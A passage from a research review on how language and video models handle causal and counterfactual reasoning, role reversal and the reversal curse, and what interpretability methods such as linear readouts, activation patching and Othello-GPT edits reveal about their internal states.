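Few studies include all of these controls, but several give evidence for a particular explanation. Chen and colleagues classified a sample of errors on CounterBench and found that 86% were errors of inference, made after the model had extracted the causal relations correctly. Since the names were invented, prior belief is very unlikely to have caused them. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) also separates the stages by testing whether a model can identify the variables and the intervention before it has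 to infer the outcome.

Prior belief seems to matter more when the premise contradicts known facts. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the scores of two models trained with reinforcement learning fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and from 64.2% to 36.0% when a question stated a false rule. In their written reasoning, the models recited the real rule instead. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) asks the same questions about an original and an altered database. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up a value, which shows that it had not ignored the alterations. On the questions with the longest reasoning, it scored 77.0% with the original data and 58.1% with the altered data. Memory may have interfered with the altered version, but it may also have helped with the original. A third database of invented names would show how large each effect is.

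Ding and Zhang tested eight open models on 80 anti-commonsense questions from CLadder. When answering directly, the models got only 35% to 52.5% right, although a linear readout could recover the correct answer from their hidden states (discussed in a later section). Ding and Zhang say the models revert to common sense. If they always did so, and every question contradicted common sense, they would score close to 0%. Scores around 50% suggest that reversion is at most part of the problem.

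Some failures fit none of the three explanations. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labeled counterfactual claims as valid, invalid or conditional. It chose "conditional" for 92% of the ambiguous claims but identified only 20% of the invalid ones, compared with 75% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Excessive hedging can therefore look like poor reasoning. Open-ended questions also remain difficult. On the benchmark in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), where models trace the long-term consequences of a false premise, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 64.6.

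### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are "causal parrots". In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) summarise this as the claim that the models can't reason causally and only reproduce causal links from their training text. Many documents state that smoking causes lung cancer, so a model can answer a question about smoking from recall, just as it can name the capital of France. A correct answer to a familiar question is therefore not evidence of causal reasoning.

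The results on invented variables are the best evidence against the view that the model only parrots its training data. No document describes how zory affects gwet, yet GPT-5.5 does as well on the nonsense questions as on the others. Memorised facts also could not explain its equal scores on the easy and hard sets. These results rule out the simplest version of the view, in which the model repeats facts it has memorised about the world. Clarke and colleagues in effect defend a more sophisticated version, in which it has memorised patterns in the questions instead. The deterministic counterfactuals count against that version too, but less decisively, since the model could have been trained on similar questions.

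At some point the disagreement becomes one about what "reasoning" means. Most people would say that a model reasons if it has learned a general procedure from text and applies it correctly to new graphs and numbers. Vervoort and Nikolaev ask only whether a model can solve the problems, not whether it "really" reasons.

The study used 25 neuron diagrams, which philosophers draw to represent puzzling cases of causation. The units in each diagram activate or block others when they fire. In one diagram, C fires and activates D, which activates E. A also fires, and would activate E through B if C did not block B. Most people say that C caused E and A did not. But E would have fired even without C, so a simple counterfactual test wrongly implies that C was not a cause. Any counterfactual probe that removes a cause has the same limitation when a backup is ready, such as a second ball rolling towards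 the same domino.

Vervoort and Nikolaev turned the diagrams into text and asked models whether the last unit fires and what causes it to fire. They report that versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini identified the causes correctly in some cases that philosophers debate. The demonstration was small, and the published GPT-4 answers come from a single run of less than an hour. For some diagrams, the correct answer rests on the researchers' own intuition. The basic cases are also well known in philosophy, so the models' training data may have included discussions of them.

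### What happened and what would have happened

In the strict procedure for counterfactuals, the first step is to infer the hidden circumstances from what actually happened. It would seem to follow that a model can't say what would have happened in a video unless it can also say what did happen. Cui (2025), in *CausalPool*, tested this with 16,384 simulated clips of a single pool ball. Some questions ask what the ball did, and others ask what it would have done with a different starting position or velocity. Cui trained copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on only one type of question and then tested them on both:

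| Training | Counterfactual questions | Descriptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 27% | about 38% |
| Descriptive only | 38% | 84% |
| Counterfactual only | 70% | 45% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

The model trained on counterfactual questions got 70% of them right but was hardly better than the untrained model at describing the clips. In one example, it reported a collision with the wall that never happened, then correctly predicted the path for a reversed velocity. Cui calls it a "blind simulator", meaning that it has learned to predict outcomes from changes described in words, without using the video.

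This is plausible, but the scores would also fit a model that extracts the ball's path from the video and uses it only for the type of question it was trained on. Repeating the counterfactual questions with a blank or mismatched video would distinguish the two explanations. A blind simulator would still score 70%, while a model that used the path would do much worse.

Either way, the result complicates the use of Pearl's ladder as a scale of difficulty. The levels rank questions by the information needed to answer them in general, not by how hard a particular question is for a particular model. A counterfactual question can be easier than describing a video if its wording and answer options supply most of what is needed. The ladder doesn't consistently predict difficulty on CLadder either. Qwen3's scores in 2025 fell from 93.8% on association to 89.8% on intervention and 71.5% on counterfactuals,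 as expected if higher levels are harder. But in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on collider bias, which belongs to the lowest level, and got 93.4% of deterministic counterfactuals right.

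## Swapping roles and reversing relations in language

"The tiger punched the panther" and "the panther punched the tiger" contain the same words but describe opposite events. A language model that treats them alike has missed an asymmetry. Models can also miss an equivalence. For example, a model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film and then be unable to name the film's director.

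Both errors involve exchanging two names, but whether a statement stays true after the exchange depends on the relation. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) writes a fact as ARB and its valid inverse as BR⁻¹A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. If Alice is Bob's mother, the valid inverse is that Bob is Alice's child. Exchanging only the names would make Bob Alice's mother, and a model that accepted this would be making the over-reversal error.

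### Who did what to whom

In linguistics, the agent is the one who acts and the patient is the one acted on. Ettinger (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, changed its predictions when the agent and patient swapped places, and found only weak sensitivity. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) ran similar tests on more models in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*. For example, the verb "served" is likely after "which customer the waitress" but not after "which waitress the customer". The models were less sensitive to such swaps than to replacing a noun, and the smallest version of GPT-2 was not sensitive to the swaps at all.

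Waitresses usually serve customers, so these tests combine grammar with plausibility. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, used events that are equally plausible both ways. They wrote 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four variants of each:

| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
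| Roles exchanged | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

They compared the hidden states for each sentence in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. For BERT they used the state at a special marker placed before the sentence, and for the others the state at the final full stop. In all four models, "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the base sentence than "The author was saved by the lawyer". This held for an estimated 95% to 100% of sentence sets in BERT and 77% to 91% in Llama 2. When 117 people rated the similarity of the sentences, they judged "The author was saved by the lawyer" to be closer to the base sentence.

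Overall similarity in these models therefore follows wording and syntax more than roles. But the sentence with exchanged roles has the same words as the base sentence, while the passive adds "was" and "by". Hidden states also carry many kinds of information, so they could encode roles without much effect on overall similarity. A reviewer of *When word order matters*, which compares language models with brain recordings, similarly cautions that this type of analysis doesn't reveal what a model encodes.

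Denning and colleagues therefore looked for role information directly. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They used a linear readout (a simple classifier fitted to the hidden states) to predict whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, and tested it on structures that were not in its training data. Its accuracy was mostly below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged 59% to 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the structures.

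These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the readout received only the difference between two hidden states. Suppose one number in the hidden state is +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if they match and +2 or −2 if they don't. A linear readout has only one cut-off, so it can't separate 0 from both +2 and −2. If +2 and −2 are equally common, the readout will be right at most 75% of the time, even though the number identifies the giver perfectly. Testing whether the readout can identify the giver would be fairer.

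The clearest positive result came from attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. In BERT, the only model tested this way, a classifier based on one head's attention was right 79% of the time. Denning and colleagues compare this with 70.3% for people, but that figure is the share of participants who rated sentences with the same roles as more similar. People asked to name the giver would probably do much better. More convincingly, the head's attention from the verb was stronger to the agent than to the patient in most of the sentence structures, so this head distinguishes roles even when word order changes. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT's predictions depend on that head.

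*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests for such dependence in newer models, including OLMo-2-13B. The prompt states that an actor will see a student, then continues "the student will be seen by the". Copying hidden states from a prompt about a linguist can change the answer from "actor" to "linguist", so the answer depends on what those states contain. But a model could answer correctly by choosing the noun it has not repeated, without representing who sees whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, which shifts a hidden state towards "agent" or "patient" and counts only effects that depend on the entity's role in the sentence.

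A model's knowledge of roles may also depend on familiar verbs. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and small language models an invented verb in active sentences of the form "The ___ has always blorked the ___", then tested them on passives. When the subjects were white things and the objects were red things, a pattern that fits no English verb, people did about as well on passives as on actives, but the models did worse on passives. The same happened with buildings and vehicles. The models succeeded only with people and drinks, where "blork" could mean something like "sip".

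Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' grammar remains tied to particular words and meanings, but word order may be a simpler explanation for part of the failure. The training sentences always put the white thing first, whereas a correct passive puts it last, so a model that had learned only the order of the nouns would get the passives wrong. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to today's leading models.

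More capable models also confuse roles under some conditions. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini misread implausible sentences as plausible ones more often when they had to do another task at the same time. GPT-4o also often failed on passive sentences.

### Roles across six languages

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tests newer models that accept images. Each of the 192 images shows a person in red and a person in blue, one doing something to the other, such as pushing or feeding them. The accompanying sentences are in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, and mention either the agent or the patient first. A model that always takes the first person mentioned as the agent will fail when the patient comes first.

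The models answer three questions: who is acting in the image, who is acting according to the sentence, and whether the sentence matches the image. Each question appears twice, with the order of the answer options swapped, to control for a preference for "A" or "B". Asking the questions separately lets a tester tell whether a wrong answer about the match came from misreading the image, misreading the sentence or comparing the two incorrectly.

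Among eight open models, Qwen3-VL-32B was nearly perfect throughout, and InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90% on every patient-first matching test. Three GPT-5.6 models also scored generally high, with some variation between languages. The failures of other models had different sources, as these examples show (percentage correct):

| Model | Language and order | Image only | Sentence only | Match |
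|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese, patient first | 99.4 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Turkish, agent first | 99.4 | 100.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Japanese, agent first | 99.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | German, patient first | 99.4 | 36.4 | 18.8 |

The German score of 18.8% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that Qwen2.5-VL-32B usually took the first person mentioned as the agent. It interpreted every patient-first sentence correctly in the other five languages, so the problem is probably specific to German, where the difference between "der Mann" and "den Mann" can determine who is acting.

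The Japanese result for InternVL3.5-8B mostly reflects a different problem, a bias towards accepting sentences. The model answered both separate questions almost perfectly, and comparing those answers outside the model would have given 99.4% accuracy, 44.9 percentage points more than it scored on the matching question. On the matching question, it accepted 99.4% of the correct sentences but also 90.3% of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy rose to 87.8% when Abtahi and Maksud used labelled examples of other actions to adjust the threshold for answering "yes", so the model's scores did distinguish correct from incorrect sentences.

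Mention order can't be the general explanation for such gaps. Among models that passed both separate tests, six of the ten largest gaps that Abtahi and Maksud list are for sentences that mention the agent first. Instructing the models to identify both agents before comparing them did not reliably help.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied language models' failure to recognise equivalent statements by fine-tuning GPT-3 on facts about fictional people. In one set of 30 facts, the name came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another set of 30, the description came first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A third set gave each fact in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

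| Order in training | Correct when tested in the same order | Correct when tested in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A low score can hide partial learning, so the team also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct name after a description. This was no higher than the probability it assigned to a random name from the data. Using larger models or more paraphrases did not help.

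Berglund and colleagues also found a gap between the two directions in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parents it had named correctly, it could identify the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

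One suggested cause of reversal failures is the way training changes a model. An update on "A is B" makes B more likely after A, but does not reward storing information about A for use when B appears. A later paper, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), supports an explanation based on prediction order. It used a controlled dataset to separate order from the meaning of inverse relations, and concluded that the models understood the relations but were biased towards the trained order. Training on both orders largely removed the difference.

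Several remedies work by making the model predict in both directions:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on each text forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.
- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares models with different training objectives. GLM, which learns to fill in blanks, reached about 80% on one reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of additional training raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points.
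- Diffusion language models learn to restore words hidden anywhere in a text. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this weakens the reversal curse but does not eliminate it.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-word prediction and changed only the training data. Their one-billion-parameter model succeeded on about half of the reversal tasks, compared with almost none when trained on the forward facts alone. The curse is therefore not an inevitable result of predicting text from left to right.

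A model can pass a reversal test without storing the fact in one form that works in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words. On invented facts about celebrities, BERT answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, the score fell to 0%. The model had to practise predicting the name, even though it saw the name in every training example.

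Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the hidden states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent step from one to the other using a linear readout. They take this as evidence that the model stores the two as separate entries, though they note a more complex connection could exist.

They also tested for over-reversal. After learning that "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model that only associated the two words might complete "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". None of the successful models did so. The same test is less informative on their other dataset, which used abstract symbols. Each symbol had its own correct completion in the training data, so a model could avoid the reversed answer by remembering the correct one.

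### Facts in the prompt

The reversal curse largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt. GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters reversed 97% to 100% of Berglund and colleagues' invented facts when the prompt included the fact and three worked examples.

When the prompt states that A is B and asks who B is, the model can find B in the statement and copy the name linked to it, which works for any pair of names. When the fact is stored only in the model's weights, the prompt contains only B, and the model has to recall A from it. Training on "A is B" has only taught the model to recall B from A.

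Smaller models may not have learned to reverse facts given in a prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) tested models about the size of GPT-2 on statements about fathers and sons and found a bias against the reversed direction even when the statement was in the prompt.

Suppose a model can name the symptoms of a rare disease but can't name the disease from its symptoms. It may still understand the causal relation and fail only because nearly every text it was trained on named the disease first. Stating the relation in the prompt, as CLadder does, separates failures of recall from failures of reasoning.

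### Does next-word prediction ignore direction?

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that next-word training treats text the same in either direction and may therefore fail to capture causal and temporal order. Its central theorem is that for any model of a text, a relabelled version has the same loss on the reversed text. The theorem assumes that the reversed text splits into the same tokens (the units a model reads) in reverse order, and that the model encodes relative positions or can flip its numbering of positions.

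The proof sketch also reverses the mask that hides upcoming words, so the model reads the reversed text from the end and sees the words in their original order. The equality is then almost automatic, and it doesn't show that a model reading from left to right would learn both versions equally well.

Sahasrabudhe's other argument, from information theory, is stronger. Suppose half the entries in a tiny collection are "rain mud" and the other half "hose mud". The best possible prediction losses, in nats (a unit of information), are:

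| | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Reversed order | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The totals are equal because the probability of a whole text is the same whichever end we start from. But a model trained on the original collection gives "rain mud" a probability of one half and "mud rain" a probability of zero, so it has learned the order. Sahasrabudhe acknowledges that real language is not reversible. A model that fits it perfectly would reproduce its asymmetries, even though the lowest possible loss is the same in both directions. The argument does establish that the loss function doesn't identify either direction as the causal one, so the model has to get that information from the data.

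In practice, *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) found a small but consistent difference between how well large models predict the next token and the previous one. The paper attributes this partly to computational complexity, since some processes are easier to compute forwards than backwards. For instance, multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from the product.

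To remove the influence of language, Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, trained a small GPT-2 network on 40,000 pairs of random eight-character strings. In the forward task, each input string has one correct output. Several inputs, K of them, share the same output, so the inverse task has K equally good answers and its loss can't fall below the natural logarithm of K. The measure of interest is how far the loss stays above this minimum:

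| K | Forward loss | Inverse loss | Minimum inverse loss | Inverse loss above minimum | Gap between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 | 3.60 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 3.68 | 1.61 | 2.07 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 3.65 | 2.08 | 1.57 | 0.90 |

A simpler network that predicts all eight characters at once had a gap of only 0.22 at K = 5. Sahasrabudhe attributes the larger gap to the GPT-2 architecture or the way it learns, assuming that the data favour neither direction. However, the total inverse loss hardly changes with K, and the gap appears because the forward task becomes much easier. At K = 5, the forward task has only 8,000 different answers, each appearing five times, while the inverse task has 40,000 answers that appear once each. Repetition could therefore explain much of the gap. The simpler network also trained for longer, used a higher learning rate and came closer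 to the minimum loss in both directions.

With a GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, the gap was under 0.1 at K = 5, and at K = 8 the inverse task came slightly closer to its minimum than the forward task. The study also trains each direction separately, so it doesn't test whether learning one direction helps with the other, which is the question behind the reversal curse. It treats the direction with only one answer as the causal one, although a single disease can cause different symptoms in different people.

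### Separating role, order and cause

Reversing a video reverses the order of its events, but text can mention an effect before its cause, as in "the road flooded because it rained". Passives and the patient-first sentences in *ROLECUE* can test whether a model identifies the agent by the order of mention, but not whether it distinguishes the agent from the cause, because a person who pushes something, for example, is both.

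A suitable set of sentences can separate order and grammar from causal direction. In each of these, the strike is the cause:

| Sentence | Cause mentioned first | Cause is the verb's subject |
|---|---|---|
| The strike caused the shortage | Yes | Yes |
| It was the shortage that the strike caused | No | Yes |
| It was the strike that the shortage resulted from | Yes | No |
| The shortage resulted from the strike | No | No |

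After each sentence, a tester could state that nothing else could have caused the shortage and ask whether preventing the strike would have prevented it. The answer should be yes for all four. Exchanging "strike" and "shortage" in the sentences gives four more, and the answer to the same question should then be no if the strike had other causes too. Either event can plausibly lead to the other, so background knowledge doesn't reveal the answers. A model that assumes the cause comes first would fail on two of the original four sentences, as would one that assumes the cause is the subject.

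Grammar and causal direction can't be separated completely, because the sentence itself states the direction. A model could get all eight right by learning that the subject of "caused" is the cause and the subject of "resulted from" is the effect. It would then read the causal claim correctly without needing to know how strikes lead to shortages. Testing for that knowledge requires questions the sentence does not answer, such as whether a large stockpile would have prevented the shortage.

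## Reading and editing hidden states

Kling 3.0 could generate a video in which a car on an icy road stops as quickly as it would on a dry one. Either the model never computed how ice affects braking, or it did but failed to use the result. Output tests can't distinguish between these explanations because they show only the final video. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also record its hidden states and change them to see whether the output changes accordingly.

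### Readouts, erasure and patching

A linear readout multiplies each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and test them on new ones. Suppose a state has only two numbers, (5, 0), and the weights for "heavy ball" are 0.6 and 0.8. The total is 3, so with a cut-off of 0 the readout classifies the ball as heavy.

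The weights also define a direction in the space of possible states. We erase this direction by subtracting the part of the state that lies along it, which gives (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). This operation makes the total 0 for every state, so this readout can no longer separate heavy from light. We then run the rest of the network and check whether the output changes. Steering moves the state along the direction, for example until the total is −3. Activation patching replaces the state with one from another run, such as a run with a light ball.

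A successful readout shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. The information may also have been obvious in the input, since a network computes its hidden states from its input and can't add information that the input lacks. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) therefore compares each score with a floor, the score achievable from simple parts of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the whole input. In one experiment, small networks learned to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, the readout score for a quantity they needed fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The readout recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the lower score doesn't show that the networks represented the quantity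 less well.

If erasing a direction changes the output, the output depended on something in that direction, though not necessarily on the variable the researcher had in mind. If the output doesn't change, the network may hold the same information elsewhere. Patching can show that a state is enough to produce a certain output, but the interpretation depends on the layer, because a state near the end of the network may contain little more than the finished answer. Steering can produce the expected output without recreating a state that the model would reach by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines this problem.

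### Causal Tongue-Tie

Ding and Zhang used all of these methods on 80 anti-commonsense items from CLadder. For each item, they wrote two matched prompts, one asking whether the first variable causes the second and the other asking the reverse. They fitted a linear readout to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, using only commonsense items, then applied it unchanged to the anti-commonsense ones. The readout was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. The gap remained in larger models. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer the evidence supports but fall back on common sense when they answer, and they call this "causal tongue-tie".

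They then edited the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B. For 30 pairs of prompts, they measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed within each pair. Erasing the direction along which such pairs differ most reduced this difference by 96.3%. Erasing a direction obtained the same way from nonsense items reduced it by 31.7%, and erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

Shifting the hidden state along the main direction did not improve the answers. Accuracy was 50.0% before the shift, 51.2% after a moderate shift and 48.7% after a larger one. With 80 items, the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

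The patching experiment used 42 items that the model had answered wrongly. Copying in the final hidden state from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly raised accuracy from 0% to 57.1%. Copying the state from a random item raised it to 31.0%, and adding the average difference between the two groups raised it to 19.0%.

### What the readout may be reading

The readout and the yes-or-no answers seem to involve different tasks. The readout has to distinguish a question about smoking causing cancer from one about cancer causing smoking. In a world where smoking prevents cancer, the effect has the opposite sign from the commonsense version but still runs from smoking to cancer. The story also states this direction, so a readout could succeed by detecting whether the variables appear in the same order in the question and the story, without any inference from the figures. That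 would explain why a readout fitted on commonsense items works almost perfectly on the others. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label is partly confounded with the format of the question.

The reported percentages support the same conclusion. The 99.4% readout accuracy equals 159 out of 160, so the readout was apparently scored on both members of each pair. The yes-or-no accuracies fit a total of 80, and "yes" was correct for 38 of those. Comparing 97% with 50% is then misleading, because reading a stated direction is much easier than calculating an effect.

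Ding and Zhang tested whether the readout merely detects causal words. On Qwen2.5-14B, it accepted all 20 direct causal relations after they had removed the causal verbs, and it rejected all 20 false claims that one variable "causes" another. But with an older set of templates, it also accepted every case in which two variables only shared a common cause. They wrote stricter items that separate direct causes, common causes and mere correlation, and the readout classified all of these correctly. The model's own answers to these items were also all correct, so there was no gap between the readout and the answers to explain.

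The readout also depends on sentence form. Ding and Zhang phrased the items in five ways. Readouts fitted and tested on the same phrasing were right at least 95% of the time, but those tested on a different phrasing averaged 67.2%, and some combinations were at chance. When two related types of item were left out of the fitting data, the readout's accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, although the model answered every question of that type correctly.

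Qwen2.5-7B's scores also count against the idea that the models revert to common sense. Reverting should have helped it on the commonsense items, but it got only 53.7% of them right, hardly more than the 50.0% it got on the anti-commonsense ones. Some models showed a simpler pattern of answering "yes". Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B did so on all 80 anti-commonsense items, and Mistral-7B did so on 95% of them.

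The editing experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. Ding and Zhang edited the last of the model's 28 layers, after which the network only converts the final state into probabilities for the next word. Removing the largest difference between two prompts at that point is almost bound to make the predictions more alike. Doing so reduced the difference in predictions by 96.3%, but removing everything a linear readout could use to recover the label reduced it by only 21.6%. Most of the first reduction therefore probably comes from something other than the label.

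The patching result has an even simpler explanation. Copying the final state from a donor item makes the model give the donor's answer, whatever the original question was. The model had answered all the donor items correctly, so the patched answer is right exactly when both items have the same correct answer. To produce the reported 57.1%, 24 of the 42 pairs must have shared a correct answer.

The strongest evidence for a problem with expression comes from changing the answer format. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B on the 80 items, with the correct answer to the yes-or-no questions always "yes":

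| Question format | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choose between the two causal directions, labelled A and B | 100% |
| Choose the right arrow | 97.5% |
| Is there a direct effect? | 96.3% |
| Does one cause the other? | 68.8% |
| Is it a "real" cause? | 23.7% |

Option A was always the correct direction, so a preference for "A" could have raised the scores. The 7B model, at least, doesn't prefer "A" in general, since it got only 37.5% right when A stood for "Yes, it does cause it" and B for "No". The low score for "real" causes may be partly reasonable, because someone could take the question to be about the actual world instead of the story. The experiment does show that a model can identify the direction stated in a story and still deny it in a differently worded answer.

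Written reasoning removes much of the difficulty. When Qwen2.5-7B was given worked examples with reasoning before each answer, its score on the "real cause" question rose from 11.3% to 78.7%, although Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a rule the examples convey. The main comparison uses older models that answer immediately. GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets nearly all such questions right.

A better experiment would use pairs of prompts with the same words but different figures. In the earlier smoking example, swapping the cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers within each group reverses the correct answer. A readout that recovered the correct answer in both versions would have to use the figures. Patching a middle layer could then test whether the model uses the same information to answer.

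### Othello-GPT

The classic evidence that a model uses an internal state comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. The network received only the moves, not the rules or the board, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this held even in branches of the game that the training data had not covered, so memorised sequences can't explain the network's success.

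*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that a nonlinear readout recovered the contents of the board's squares from the hidden states with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. Linear readouts did poorly, which raised the worry, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the nonlinear readout had computed the board state itself rather than extracting it from the hidden states.

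Nanda and colleagues largely resolved this in 2023, when they found that linear readouts work if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so a number that is high for "my" discs indicates black on one move and white on the next, and no single cut-off can recover the colour. In Garg's re-analysis, the "mine" and "yours" version also has the strongest support, while the linear readout for black and white scores below the floor.

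The editing experiments then tested whether the network uses this board. Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play in the empty square and trap the white disc. If a researcher turns the white disc black in the hidden state, that row no longer makes the move legal, although the input moves are unchanged. After such edits, Othello-GPT predicted moves that matched the edited board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues got this result with a simple linear edit.

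This is a counterfactual probe inside the model, and its result is much more informative than a flipped yes-or-no answer. Changing one disc can make some moves legal and others illegal, so an edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce the right set of legal moves.

The edits don't show how the network computes its board. It might apply one general procedure for placing and flipping discs, or thousands of narrow rules, each covering a few squares in a particular arrangement. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual units whose activity follows such rules, but also describes the network as first updating the board and then predicting moves from it. These accounts are compatible, because many local rules can together maintain a board that the rest of the network uses. If the network works this way, its internal board should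 contain errors in rare positions that no rule covers, and its predicted moves should follow those errors.

Later studies found board representations in other networks too. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of games with different rules. These networks still predicted moves almost optimally, and linear readouts could recover the board for each game, although less accurately than in networks trained on a single game. Othello is easier than video in one respect, because the list of moves completely determines the board, while a video may not determine an object's mass.

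### Speed, gravity and mass in video models

Esmati and colleagues, whose readout detected impossible events, also recovered a ball's initial velocity from the hidden states of three video generators. The readouts explained 88% of the variation in velocity for one model and at least 99% for the other two. Readouts of plausibility worked best in the middle and later layers, but adding noise to early layers generally did the most damage. So the layer where information is easiest to read may not be the one that most affects the output.

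Esmati and colleagues say that video models "know more than they show", partly because a linear readout of the compressed input video could not tell possible events from impossible ones. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, applied a linear readout to the size of the frame-to-frame changes in the same kind of compressed video, and it chose the possible video in 78% of pairs. The input therefore contained the information, but in a form that a purely linear readout could not use.

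Ghorbani also tested the claim on models that generate human movement, which produce an estimate of the finished motion at every step. A linear readout of the hidden states predicted the final motion's balance better than a direct calculation from the estimate did. This advantage disappeared when Ghorbani used equally flexible readouts for both. Adding the hidden states to the estimate improved only the prediction of how fast a jumping body falls. A fifth of the way through generation, it raised the explained variation in that speed from 35% to 43%, but most of this gain had disappeared by 60% of the way through.

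In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) read and edited physical variables in three video generators. To read the variables, they added noise to simulated videos, passed the videos through each model and recorded the hidden states around the moving ball. To edit them, they chose 52 random seeds for which each model generated a ball rolling left, and pushed the hidden states towards "right" during the first quarter of generation.

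| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in speed explained by the readout | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| Variation in gravity explained | 92% | 90% | 61% |
| Variation in mass explained | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Balls that rolled right after a push to the right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Balls that rolled right when the prompt said so | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Balls that still rolled left after a push to the left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

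The result for gravity is notable because a single frame can't reveal gravity, so the model has to combine information over time. The result for mass is much less informative because all the balls had the same density. Their mass could therefore be inferred from their size, and the readouts recovered radius at least as well as mass.

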